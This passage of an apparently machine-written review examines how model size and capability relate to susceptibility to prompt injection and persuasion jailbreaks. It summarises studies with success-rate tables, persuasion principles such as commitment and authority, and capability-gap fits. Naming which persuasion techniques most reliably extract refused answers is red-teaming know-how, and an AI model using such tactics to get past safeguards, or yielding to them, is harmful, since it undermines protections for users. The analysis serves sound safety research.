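| Qwen 2.5 14B, 4-bit | 100% | 42.5% |
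| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 27.1% |

The drop from 47.0% to 42.5% is poor evidence that susceptibility had peaked. With 480 prompts per model, a difference of 4.5 points could easily be chance, and reusing the same 40 commands adds to the uncertainty. Yu and colleagues also stored the 14B model's parameters at 4 bits each so that it would fit on their hardware, which may have changed its behaviour. The rise of about 10 points between 3B and 7B is harder to dismiss, but the gap between Qwen 7B and Llama 8B is twice as large. Yu and colleagues conclude that parameter count alone does not explain vulnerability.

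The same study shows that a model's internal state can contain the distinction between instructions and data without the model acting on it. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read this distinction from the internal states of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B. In the hardest test, the classifiers for both models scored about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an easier test, a classifier separated instructions from data perfectly by an early layer of even the smallest Qwen model. These results undermine the idea that models obey planted commands because they can't tell instructions from data.

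Other studies from 2026 disagree about the effect of size:

- *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that rank search results. Larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were usually more vulnerable, but one attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on the smallest Qwen3 model, more than on any larger one.
- *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used commands hidden in web pages. They worked 4.2% of the time on small models, 0.6% on medium ones and 1.2% on large ones.
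- *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested seven open models on safety notices for pilots. Success rates ranged from 52.9% to 63.9%, with no trend between 8 billion and 120 billion parameters.

The aviation study has no matched control, and it allowed some models longer answers than others. It also counts parameters inconsistently, listing Llama 4 Scout at the 17 billion it uses for each token (out of 109 billion) but gpt-oss-120b at its total.

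Some of the disagreement may come from models that resist an attack only because they can't do the task. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that models given raw web pages often failed before they produced any usable output, which lowered the attack success rate. Suppose a small model produces usable output 40% of the time and obeys the planted command in half of those cases, while a large one produces usable output 95% of the time and obeys in a quarter of them. The attack succeeds on 20% of attempts against the small model and about 24% against the large one, so the large model looks slightly more vulnerable even though it is half as likely to obey when it produces usable output.

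On *INFUSE* (2026), a test of AI agents, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%. Nano may have ignored more of the commands, or it may have been less able to carry them out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the opposite order for Anthropic's models in a public competition. Attacks had a success rate of 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the three.

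Commercial tiers are also an imperfect guide to size. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. These descriptions concern price and speed, and a cheaper model may differ from the flagship in training as well as parameter count. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this compares generations rather than sizes.

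## Persuasion techniques used to obtain refused answers

Persuasive framing gives a model a reason to comply, which a planted command usually doesn't. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used persuasion techniques that social scientists had studied in people to get harmful answers from language models. The claim that stronger models are easier to persuade comes from this paper and is based mainly on a comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

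### Forty techniques on GPT-3.5

Zeng and colleagues compiled 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. They report grouping these into 13 broad strategies, although their table lists 15. Some techniques depend on the content of the message, such as logical appeal, and some on its supposed source, such as endorsement by an authority. Others use emotion, social norms or time pressure. The list also includes techniques the researchers class as unethical, including threats, false promises and rumours.

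The first test was a broad one on GPT-3.5. It used three harmful requests for each of 14 risk categories from OpenAI's usage policies. A model tuned for the purpose rewrote every request 20 times with every technique, producing 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests but answered many of the rewritten ones. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats generally worked poorly. Requests about fraud and illegal activity succeeded most often. Requests for hateful or violent content succeeded less often, possibly because developers had clearer guidelines for training models to refuse them.

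The best technique also depended on the type of request. Logical appeals worked well for unauthorised legal advice and less well for political campaigning, while the reverse was true of negative emotional appeals. These differences are uncertain because each combination of technique and category covers only three underlying requests.

### Forty-four requests against forty-three

The second test compared five models on 50 harmful requests. Each trial tried up to 40 techniques, stopping at the first success, so three trials allowed up to 120 prompts per request and ten trials allowed up to 400.

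| Model | Success within three trials | Success within ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 68% (34 of 50) | 92% (46 of 50) |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% (43 of 50) | 94% (47 of 50) |
| GPT-4 | 88% (44 of 50) | 92% (46 of 50) |

The other two models were Anthropic's Claude 2 and an early Claude Instant, which the paper calls Claude 1. Neither gave a harmful answer to any of the 50 requests within three trials.

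After three trials, persuasion had worked on GPT-4 for one more request than on GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues conclude from the early trials that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion, but with samples this small, chance alone could move the gap by about 13 percentage points either way. After ten trials, GPT-3.5 had answered one more request than GPT-4, which is equally weak evidence because both models were close to the maximum.

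GPT-4 also reportedly complied more often within one trial. Even one trial can involve 40 prompts. If the success rates were near 50%, a gap on 50 requests would have to be about 20 points to stand out clearly from chance.

Making so many attempts also makes the technique look more effective than any single prompt was. If every prompt were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 1.6% per prompt on GPT-3.5 and 1.8% on GPT-4 would be enough to produce the three-trial results.

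Even a reliable difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would not show an effect of size, because OpenAI has not disclosed either model's parameter count and their safety training differed. The scoring could also have favoured the researchers' conclusion, because only a detailed harmful answer scored 5, so a weaker model that complied but wrote something vague counted as having refused. But the rewriting model in this test had learned from prompts that had already worked on GPT-3.5, which should have made the attack more effective on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4.

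The gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4, ten requests after three trials, is less likely to be due to chance. But these models come from different developers, so differences in training could easily explain it.

### Understanding a message and yielding to it

Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable and helpful models understand persuasion better and so respond to it more. In McGuire's terms, such models are better at receiving the message.

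Their tests of defences give this idea some support. One defence broke up the words of a persuasive prompt with stray spaces, which reduced success within ten trials to 24% on Llama 2, 62% on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4. Success probably stayed higher on the stronger models because they could still read the damaged text. Another defence told the model to resist persuasion, which reduced success to 30% on Llama 2, 12% on GPT-3.5 and 38% on GPT-4. The resulting gap between 19 successful requests on GPT-4 and 6 on GPT-3.5 is much better evidence of a difference between the two than 44 against 43, though it may only mean that GPT-3.5 followed the added instruction more strictly.

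A third defence used another model to reduce each prompt to its underlying request. The attacks' success rate fell to between 2% and 4% on all three models. The models almost always refused the plain requests, so the persuasive wording must have been responsible for most of the earlier successes. But the defence also lowered GPT-4's score on a test of general conversation from 8.97 to 6.65 out of 10.

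A model can understand a persuasive argument and still refuse the request. Claude 2 could presumably follow an argument at least as well as Llama 2 7B, yet it complied with none of the 50 requests, while Llama 2 complied with 34. If a model almost never complies, understanding the message better adds very little risk.

Zeng and colleagues allow for this by limiting their claim to model families that are susceptible to persuasion. That makes the claim hard to test, because any family that resists falls outside it. The limit also implies that training determines whether the effect appears. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training may explain Claude's resistance, but they did not test this. Other attacks also succeeded on at most 4% of requests to the Claude models, so the resistance was not specific to persuasion.

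Newer Claude models sometimes give in to persuasion, and later releases are not consistently more resistant. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested each model with one persuasive version of each of 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models rated it as one. The success rates were 3.00% for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% for Fable 5 and 7.63% for the later Fable 5.1. The prompts for Fable 5.1 came from a newer attacking model, which may account for part of its higher rate. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacking model, but their rates still differed by a factor of about seven.

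The three models differed much less under an attack that revised its prompts in response to the model's answers, with rates of 8.52%, 5.02% and 8.75%. Models that are similarly vulnerable to one attack can therefore differ a good deal in their resistance to persuasion. Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes, so these results don't show whether size affects vulnerability.

### Persuasion with matched controls

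Zeng and colleagues compared persuasive prompts with plain requests, so part of the effect could have come from the rewording itself. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter design. The researchers tested each of seven principles of influence on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is known for describing these principles, was part of the team.

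Every persuasive prompt had a control of similar length, tone and context that left out the persuasion principle. In both authority prompts, the user claimed that someone had vouched for the request. This was a famous AI developer in the persuasive version and an unknown person with no knowledge of AI in the control. The request was either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. There were 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations of principle, request and prompt version, or 28,000 in all.

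Compliance averaged 33.3% with the controls and 72.0% with the persuasive prompts:

| Principle | Insult: control | Insult: persuasive | Lidocaine: control | Lidocaine: persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment (a milder request first) | 18.8% | 100% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Liking (praise) | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
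| Scarcity (limited time) | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof (others complied) | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

Compliance with the same lidocaine question ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the seven controls. The bare question had the lowest rate, and a control with a friendly but irrelevant introduction had the highest. Incidental wording can evidently change GPT-4o mini's compliance as much as a principle of influence can. The large sample doesn't remove this problem, because the 28,000 conversations repeat just 28 scripts. They give a precise compliance rate for each script but a much less certain one for each principle, and Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles.

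Commitment, the most reliable technique, may work through in-context learning rather than social pressure. The assistant first complies with a milder request, so the conversation already contains an example of compliance when the user makes the objectionable one. This resembles many-shot jailbreaking with a single shot.

### The smaller and larger GPT-4o

Meincke and colleagues also tested requests involving three more insults and two more drugs. On these five requests, persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 22% to 51%. They then piloted all seven requests on the larger GPT-4o, which made 49 combinations of request and persuasion principle. In 12 of them, GPT-4o always complied, even with the control prompt. In another 10, it never complied with either version. Among the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

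Setting a rise of 10 points against one of 28 is not quite fair, because the GPT-4o figure leaves out 22 combinations and the GPT-4o mini figure leaves out none. The published numbers allow a rough comparison over all 49, on the assumption that persuasion changed nothing where GPT-4o already complied every time:

| Model | Average compliance, controls | Average compliance, persuasive prompts |
|---|---|---|
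| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 43% |

By this estimate, the larger model was harder to persuade but complied more often with prompts that used no persuasion. A study that reported only the persuasive prompts would show a modest advantage for the larger model and omit its higher baseline compliance.

The pilot is weak evidence about the effect of model size, though. OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count, and the two may have had different safety training. The researchers had also adjusted the prompts in their main experiment to avoid rates near 0% or 100%, which probably made the prompts better suited to GPT-4o mini.

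*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), which tested whether persuasive wording in an answer makes a model grade it too generously, found the opposite order for the same two models. It reports that GPT-4o was more susceptible than GPT-4o mini, and Llama 3.1 70B more than Llama 3.1 8B. The trend was not consistent, because the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B was also highly susceptible.

The two studies may disagree because grading involves no trained refusal. A larger model could be better at understanding a persuasive appeal in both cases, but resist it more when it has learned to decline the request. Another possible explanation for the reversal is the difference in prompts.

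### Newer models with reasoning

A larger follow-up by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. The researchers asked the models how to make six regulated substances across 126,000 conversations, again with matched controls. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

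Commitment again had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, followed by unity, from 23% to 45%. Authority raised compliance only from 25% to 35%, much less than in the first study, but this study's prompts were different, with a famous scientist or a stranger asking the question directly.

The average rise was 16 points, compared with 39 in the first study. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* presents this as good news, since newer models appear harder to sway. Meincke and colleagues also think reasoning models are more resistant, and found that the models sometimes identified flattery as a tactic while reasoning. They add that the first study used an easier request, the insult. But the rise for the lidocaine question alone was 38 points in that study, so the insult can't explain the difference.

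A more serious complication is that the researchers picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This leaves room for persuasion to have an effect, but it makes the 35.3% a poor measure of how often the models answer dangerous questions in general. Because the requests, prompts and models all changed between the two studies, the smaller rise can't be attributed to reasoning alone. The follow-up also doesn't compare model sizes, since all three models are their developers' smaller, cheaper versions.

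### Seven principles on six open models

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues, 2025) used the same seven principles to test six open models on 520 harmful requests. An uncensored model rewrote each request once for each principle. The attack counted as a success if any of the seven versions worked, while the plain request had only one attempt.

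Seven attempts would raise the success rate even without persuasion. The formula for repeated attempts gives an upper limit for the plain requests, since the true figure is lower if some requests are harder than others. Adding this limit to the published results changes how they look:

| Model | Plain request, one attempt | Plain request, most that seven attempts could achieve | Seven persuasive versions |
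|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 78% | 71.7% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 10% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 79% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 14% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 81% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 5% | 29.4% |

For Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, the persuasive versions succeeded at least twice as often as repetition could explain. For the other three models, repeating the plain request might have worked just as often, so the success rates don't show that persuasion made a difference.

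The models also differed in which principles worked best. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues ranked the principles by how much harmful information the answers contained. Authority came first for Gemma 3 and Phi-4, unity for DeepSeek-R1, and scarcity for the other three models. Reciprocity came last for every model except Llama 3, for which authority came last. A study that used only authority claims could therefore rank the models differently from one that used only scarcity.

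These rankings depend on a single rewriting model and one set of requests, and the paper doesn't give the models' parameter counts. Some of the successes also produced little harmful information. With Llama 3, the persuasive prompts succeeded on 45.8% of requests, but its answers to them averaged only 0.079 for harmful information on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Large differences at the same size

Models with nearly the same number of parameters can differ more in their response to persuasion than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested five persuasion techniques on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the same 50 requests as Zeng and colleagues and judged the answers in three ways:

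| Method of judging | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the answer | 26% | 68% | 92% | 62% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 2% | 18% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 22% | 36% | 100% | 52.7% |

The average success rate was 6.7% under one judge and 62% under the other, a much larger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The three models ranked in the same order under both judges, with Llama 2 the most resistant and Vicuna the least. The models are similar in size, so training is the most likely reason for the difference. Success also depends on the number of attempts: Llama 2's rate was at most 26% in this study, with five prompts per request, but 92% when Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 400.

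*HarmBench* (2024) also concludes that training data and methods matter far more than size. It tested a wider range of models, 33 in total, with 18 attacks, including the one from Zeng and colleagues. Success rates were similar within model families but very different between them. This conclusion covers attacks in general, so it could hide a trend specific to persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues also used the persuasion technique, but they looked for a trend with capability instead of size.

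## Whether more capable models resist persuasion better

Most tests of persuasion try one attack method on several models. The persuader's skill also matters, because a model that resists a clumsy appeal may give in to a better one. Panfilov and colleagues therefore used language models of different strengths as both attackers and targets.

### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

The current version of their paper covers more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 targets. The first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500, and the later title replaces "laws" with "trends". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The attackers used four methods that imitate human persuaders, including one based on a list of persuasion techniques. They had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

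More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. Attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers also did better if they scored well on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. That would make sense if the attacks depend on understanding people, though models that score well in one subject tend to score well in others.

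Panfilov and colleagues measured the difference between the two models as a capability gap:

capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The scores are shares of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). This scale gives more weight to improvements near the top. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the logit, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.81. For each target, the researchers then fitted a line:

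logit(success rate) = *k* × capability gap + *b*

The slope *k* sets how much a better attacker raises the success rate, and the constant *b* sets that rate when the attacker's and target's scores are equal.

The paper gives the median fit as *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, but the minus sign is probably a mistake. In the appendix, *b* is positive for 19 of the 23 targets that are not outliers, so the median should be positive too. The sign makes a large difference:

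| Attacker's score | Target's score | Capability gap | Success rate if *b* = +0.79 | Success rate if *b* = −0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.62 | +1.25 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.62 | 0.85 | −1.25 | 20% | 5% |

An attacker can be somewhat weaker than its target and still succeed half the time if the constant is positive, but it has to be stronger if the constant is negative. The slope is the same in both cases, so the sign doesn't affect the conclusion that a more capable target is harder to persuade.

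These rates also count any success within 25 attempts. If every attempt were equally likely to work, a rate of 69% would require a chance of about 4.6% per attempt, and a rate of 20% would require about 0.9%.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Several early Llama models gave in less often than their capability scores predicted, probably because Meta had put a lot of effort into their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues had no direct measure of safety training, so they could not separate its effect from that of capability. Newer models tend to have both higher scores and more thorough safety training, so the effect of capability estimated from the fitted line also includes the effect of safety training.

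Comparing the constants for individual targets within a family provides a partial check, because models from one family usually have more similar training. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, *b* broadly rises with size, so an attacker that matches its target on the benchmark does better against a large model than a small one.

This is compatible with large models being harder for any given attacker to persuade. Suppose a small model scores 0.4 and has a *b* of 0.3, while a large one scores 0.7 and has a *b* of 1. With a slope of 1.73 for both, an attacker that scores 0.4 succeeds 57% of the time against the small model and 24% against the large one. But an attacker that scores 0.7 succeeds 73% of the time against the large model, so the large model loses to an attacker with its own score more often than the small model does.

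The rising constants fit the idea that larger models understand persuasion better, but they could also come from the choice of scale. The equation assumes that a one-logit gain in capability helps an attacker as much as it helps a target resist. If it helps the attacker more, the attacker's advantage at equal scores will grow as both models improve, and *b* will rise with it.

### Attacks that contain no argument

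In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) added short strings of tokens to prompts and checked whether the model's answer changed. The tokens were chosen at random or by an automated search. These strings contain no reasoning, so a small model can't resist them by failing to understand an argument.

Howe and colleagues ran most of their experiments on classifiers, models that sort text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. They built the classifiers from Pythia models with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly before the attack, so that a small model's ordinary mistakes would not count as successes.

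Without safety training, larger models did not reliably resist attacks better. When Pythia models classified film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the smallest model and less than 20% on the largest. On spam classification, however, it succeeded more often on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the models compared the lengths of two words. Among Qwen models, size gave some benefit on two of the four classification tasks.

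The trend was much clearer for safety-trained Qwen models that had to refuse harmful requests. Each larger model resisted the attack better than the next smaller one. The scoring makes this result more convincing because it probably favored the smaller models. Howe and colleagues tested each model only on requests it had refused without an attack. The largest model refused about 98% of them, while the smallest refused about 56% and so was probably tested only on the ones it refused most firmly.

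Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which they think larger models learn from more efficiently. The comparison is imperfect because refusing a request and classifying an email are different tasks, but they tested the explanation on the classifiers using adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of examples from the pool and ordinary examples.

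Five rounds of training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but more total computation because each round required more. They may have needed fewer rounds partly because they started out more resistant. Where large models did start with an advantage, they kept it, but training did not increase it.

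Model size helped more when the attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models to resist attack strings at the end of the prompt, then moved the string to 90% of the way through. The large models kept most of their resistance, while the small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, training did not reliably protect models of any size. This suggests that a large model may resist an unfamiliar persuasive appeal if it resembles what the model saw in training, but may have no advantage if it doesn't.

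### Whether attack or defence gains more from computation

Howe and colleagues also asked whether attackers or defenders benefit when both use more computation. For Pythia spam classifiers of different sizes, they plotted the computation needed for an attack to succeed 2% of the time against the computation used for adversarial training, on logarithmic axes. The slope was below 1 at every size, so when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to maintain the same success rate.

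Small differences in slope have large effects as spending on training grows. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a developer who spent 1,024 times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only 32 times as much.

But the lines for larger models were higher, so the attacker needed more computation for the same amount of training. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more computation than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility rather than a forecast. The largest model in the plot has about 12 billion parameters, and defending a larger model would also take more computation.

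This research considers an attacker with more resources, while Panfilov and colleagues consider a more capable one. The two are related but not interchangeable, because a weak persuader won't necessarily find a good argument by trying for longer.

### Small models that lose track of the request

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that small models sometimes resist an elaborate attack because they can't follow it. They tested 59 instruction-tuned models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They made 70 harmful requests, both plainly and with 12 kinds of attack, and used a classifier to judge the answers.

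Across all 59 models, size had almost no relationship with the average attack success rate. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, was +0.11, well within the range of chance. But larger models tended to be more vulnerable to two attacks written in meaningful language, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50, both still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. One attack evolves variations on jailbreaks that people had written, and the other embeds the request in an elaborate set of instructions. In the SmolLM2 family, the first attack's success rate rose from 34.3% at 360 million parameters to 61.4% at 1.7 billion.

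Wang and colleagues think larger models are more vulnerable to these attacks because they understand them better. Larger models were generally better at following instructions and reasoning. More direct evidence came from a separate model that scored how relevant each answer was to the harmful request. The model families that best resisted complex attacks gave the least relevant answers, more because they lost track of what the user wanted than because they refused.

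In the extreme case of the MobiLlama family, the two models answered 53% and 64% of the plain harmful requests. When the attacker began with harmless conversation and gradually steered it towards the same goals, the attack success rate fell to 1.4% and 8.6%. Safety training can't explain this drop, since a model with effective training would have refused the plain requests. Similarly, larger models are often vulnerable to requests in languages that were rare in their training data, but the small models rarely gave harmful answers because they barely understood such requests.

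A correlation across 15 families can also reflect differences in how developers train models, which Wang and colleagues found to matter more than size. One version of the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM model answered 18.6% of the plain requests, while another, which had gone through an extra stage of training on human preferences, answered 45.7%. That stage can make a chat model more polite without making it safer.

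### Persuasion within three model families

The same experiments included persuasive rewordings based on Zeng and colleagues' techniques. Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models for comparison, one from the Qwen3 family and one from StableLM 2. Their published results make it possible to follow three families by size:

| Model | Plain request | Persuasive wording | Elaborate instructions |
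|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | 48.6% | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| SmolLM 360M | 68.6% | 41.1% | 20.0% |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 71.4% | 50.3% | 22.9% |
| StableLM 2 Chat 1.6B | 75.7% | 50.3% | 80.0% |
| StableLM 2 Chat 12B | 18.6% | 42.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.7% | 44.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.3% | 37.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.9% | 31.1% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.0% | 33.7% | 95.7% |

Persuasion made SmolLM models of every size less likely to give a harmful answer. These models already answered most harmful requests when asked plainly, so persuasion had few refusals to overcome, and the extra wording probably confused them. The relative drop was smallest for the largest model, which gave harmful answers to persuasive requests at 70% of its rate for plain requests, compared with about half for the smallest model.

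In StableLM 2, persuasion lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points on the 1.6B model and raised it by 24 points on the 12B model. The larger model refused most plain requests, so persuasion had more room to raise the success rate. It was still slightly less likely than the small one to answer a persuasive request (42.6% against 50.3%). The larger model therefore looks more resistant if a study compares success rates on persuasive prompts, but more susceptible if it compares how much persuasion raises the success rate.

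Larger Qwen3 models were less likely to answer both plain and persuasive requests, at least up to 4B. But the gap between the two rates did not shrink with size. Persuasion raised the answer rate by 8 points for the 0.6B model and 14 for the 14B model. The larger models seem to have benefited from refusing more requests in general rather than from being better at resisting persuasion itself.

With only 70 requests, differences of about 10 points could be chance, so the small changes in Qwen3 do not establish a trend. The reversal in StableLM 2 is too large to attribute to chance. The rewording may also have weakened some requests so that a compliant answer contained nothing harmful, which would make persuasion look less effective than it was.

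The last column shows how much the type of attack matters. Success with elaborate instructions more than doubled between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, while success with persuasion fell. Elaborate instructions may benefit more than persuasion from a model's ability to follow instructions closely. Training a model to refuse suspicious appeals also might not stop it from obeying a detailed format.

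High success rates on small models can exaggerate the danger. Most of the weaker model families gave repetitive answers, and in the Dolly family about 80% of the text was repetition. The two larger models repeated themselves less than 5% of the time, so a large model may give an attacker more useful information even if it complies less often.

### Framing a request as hypothetical

Another set of tests makes the same distinction between refusing and writing something useful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers seven open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Presenting a request as hypothetical was one of the most effective methods:

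| Model | Plain request | Hypothetical framing | All prompts, fully harmful answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 94% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4% | 66% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 18% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 26% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 56% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 32% | 2.8% |

The first two columns of results count partly harmful answers as successes. On that measure, the 3B Llama model was far more vulnerable to hypothetical framing than the two 8B Llama models. This fits the view that larger models resist better, although the 3B model belongs to a different release. Differences between developers were just as large. Attack success rates were 94% for Mistral 7B and 18% for Llama 3 8B, even though the two models are close in size.

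The last column covers all five types of prompt and counts only fully harmful answers. The largest model, Phi-4, has the second-highest rate, but that is only 7 answers out of 250, compared with 3 for Llama 3.2 3B, so the order means little. However, the 82% does not show that hypothetical framing usually got dangerous information out of the smallest model.

### Human attackers in public competitions

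Public competitions are a useful check because people, unlike a fixed set of prompts, can change their approach. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. The models acted as agents, so they could use tools as well as write answers. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

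The paper reports that robustness had only a limited correlation with model size, capability or amount of reasoning. It describes GPT-4.5 as about ten times larger than GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but not proportionally harder to attack. The smaller models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness. Reasoning improved robustness slightly in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and hardly at all in o3-mini.

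More capable models were still somewhat less vulnerable on average. A few pairs of models that don't fit this tendency can't disprove it, though the paper cites them to play it down. These exceptions do show that a buyer can't infer a model's robustness from its benchmark scores.

Attacks usually succeeded more often when participants planted instructions in material the agent read (27.1%) than when they attacked directly in conversation (5.7%). The overall rankings may therefore be a poor measure of resistance to persuasion, which normally happens in conversation. Participants also chose which models to attack, and OpenAI's o3 was added late, when people already knew what worked on other models.

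Gray Swan's next competition focused on planted instructions and required attackers to conceal what they had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more capable models in the group. Participants saw the models under random names, and most models were attacked by 130 to 160 people, so reputation and unequal attention probably don't explain the spread.

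The correlation with capability was again weak. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, so the published rates no longer describe the newest models. The most recent round was in August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Automated tests give similar results. *INFUSE* reports a correlation of −0.28 between MMLU-Pro scores and the success of planted commands across 19 models. Capability would then account for about 8% of the variation between models, and with so few models, a correlation that small could easily be chance. Attack success correlated more strongly, at about +0.50, with the number of steps a model normally took to finish its work. A model that takes more steps may come across the planted command more often, but the correlation disappeared in comparisons between runs of the same model.

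### An attacker who stays the same and one who improves

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different obstacles to an attack. A very small model may be protected because it doesn't understand a persuasive message, and larger models lose that protection. A larger model can learn more from its safety training, but only if its developer provides enough of it. Persuasion should therefore work best on models that understand it well and have weak safety training. The 12B StableLM model fits this description better than the small SmolLM models or the best-defended commercial ones.

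Panfilov and colleagues found a clearer benefit from capability than the competitions did, and part of the reason may be what they held constant. Their equation gives the success rate for a particular attacker. In the real world, attackers have access to better models too. The median fit, with its constant taken as +0.79, shows how much this matters:

| Target's score | Attacker stays at 0.60 | Attacker stays 0.10 behind the target | Attacker matches the target |
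|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 69% | 52% | 69% |
| 0.70 | 51% | 51% | 69% |
| 0.80 | 29% | 46% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 9% | 35% | 69% |

A target that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 becomes much safer from an attacker that stays the same, but no safer from one that improves at the same pace. The last column may even be too favourable to the target, because *b* rises with size in the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

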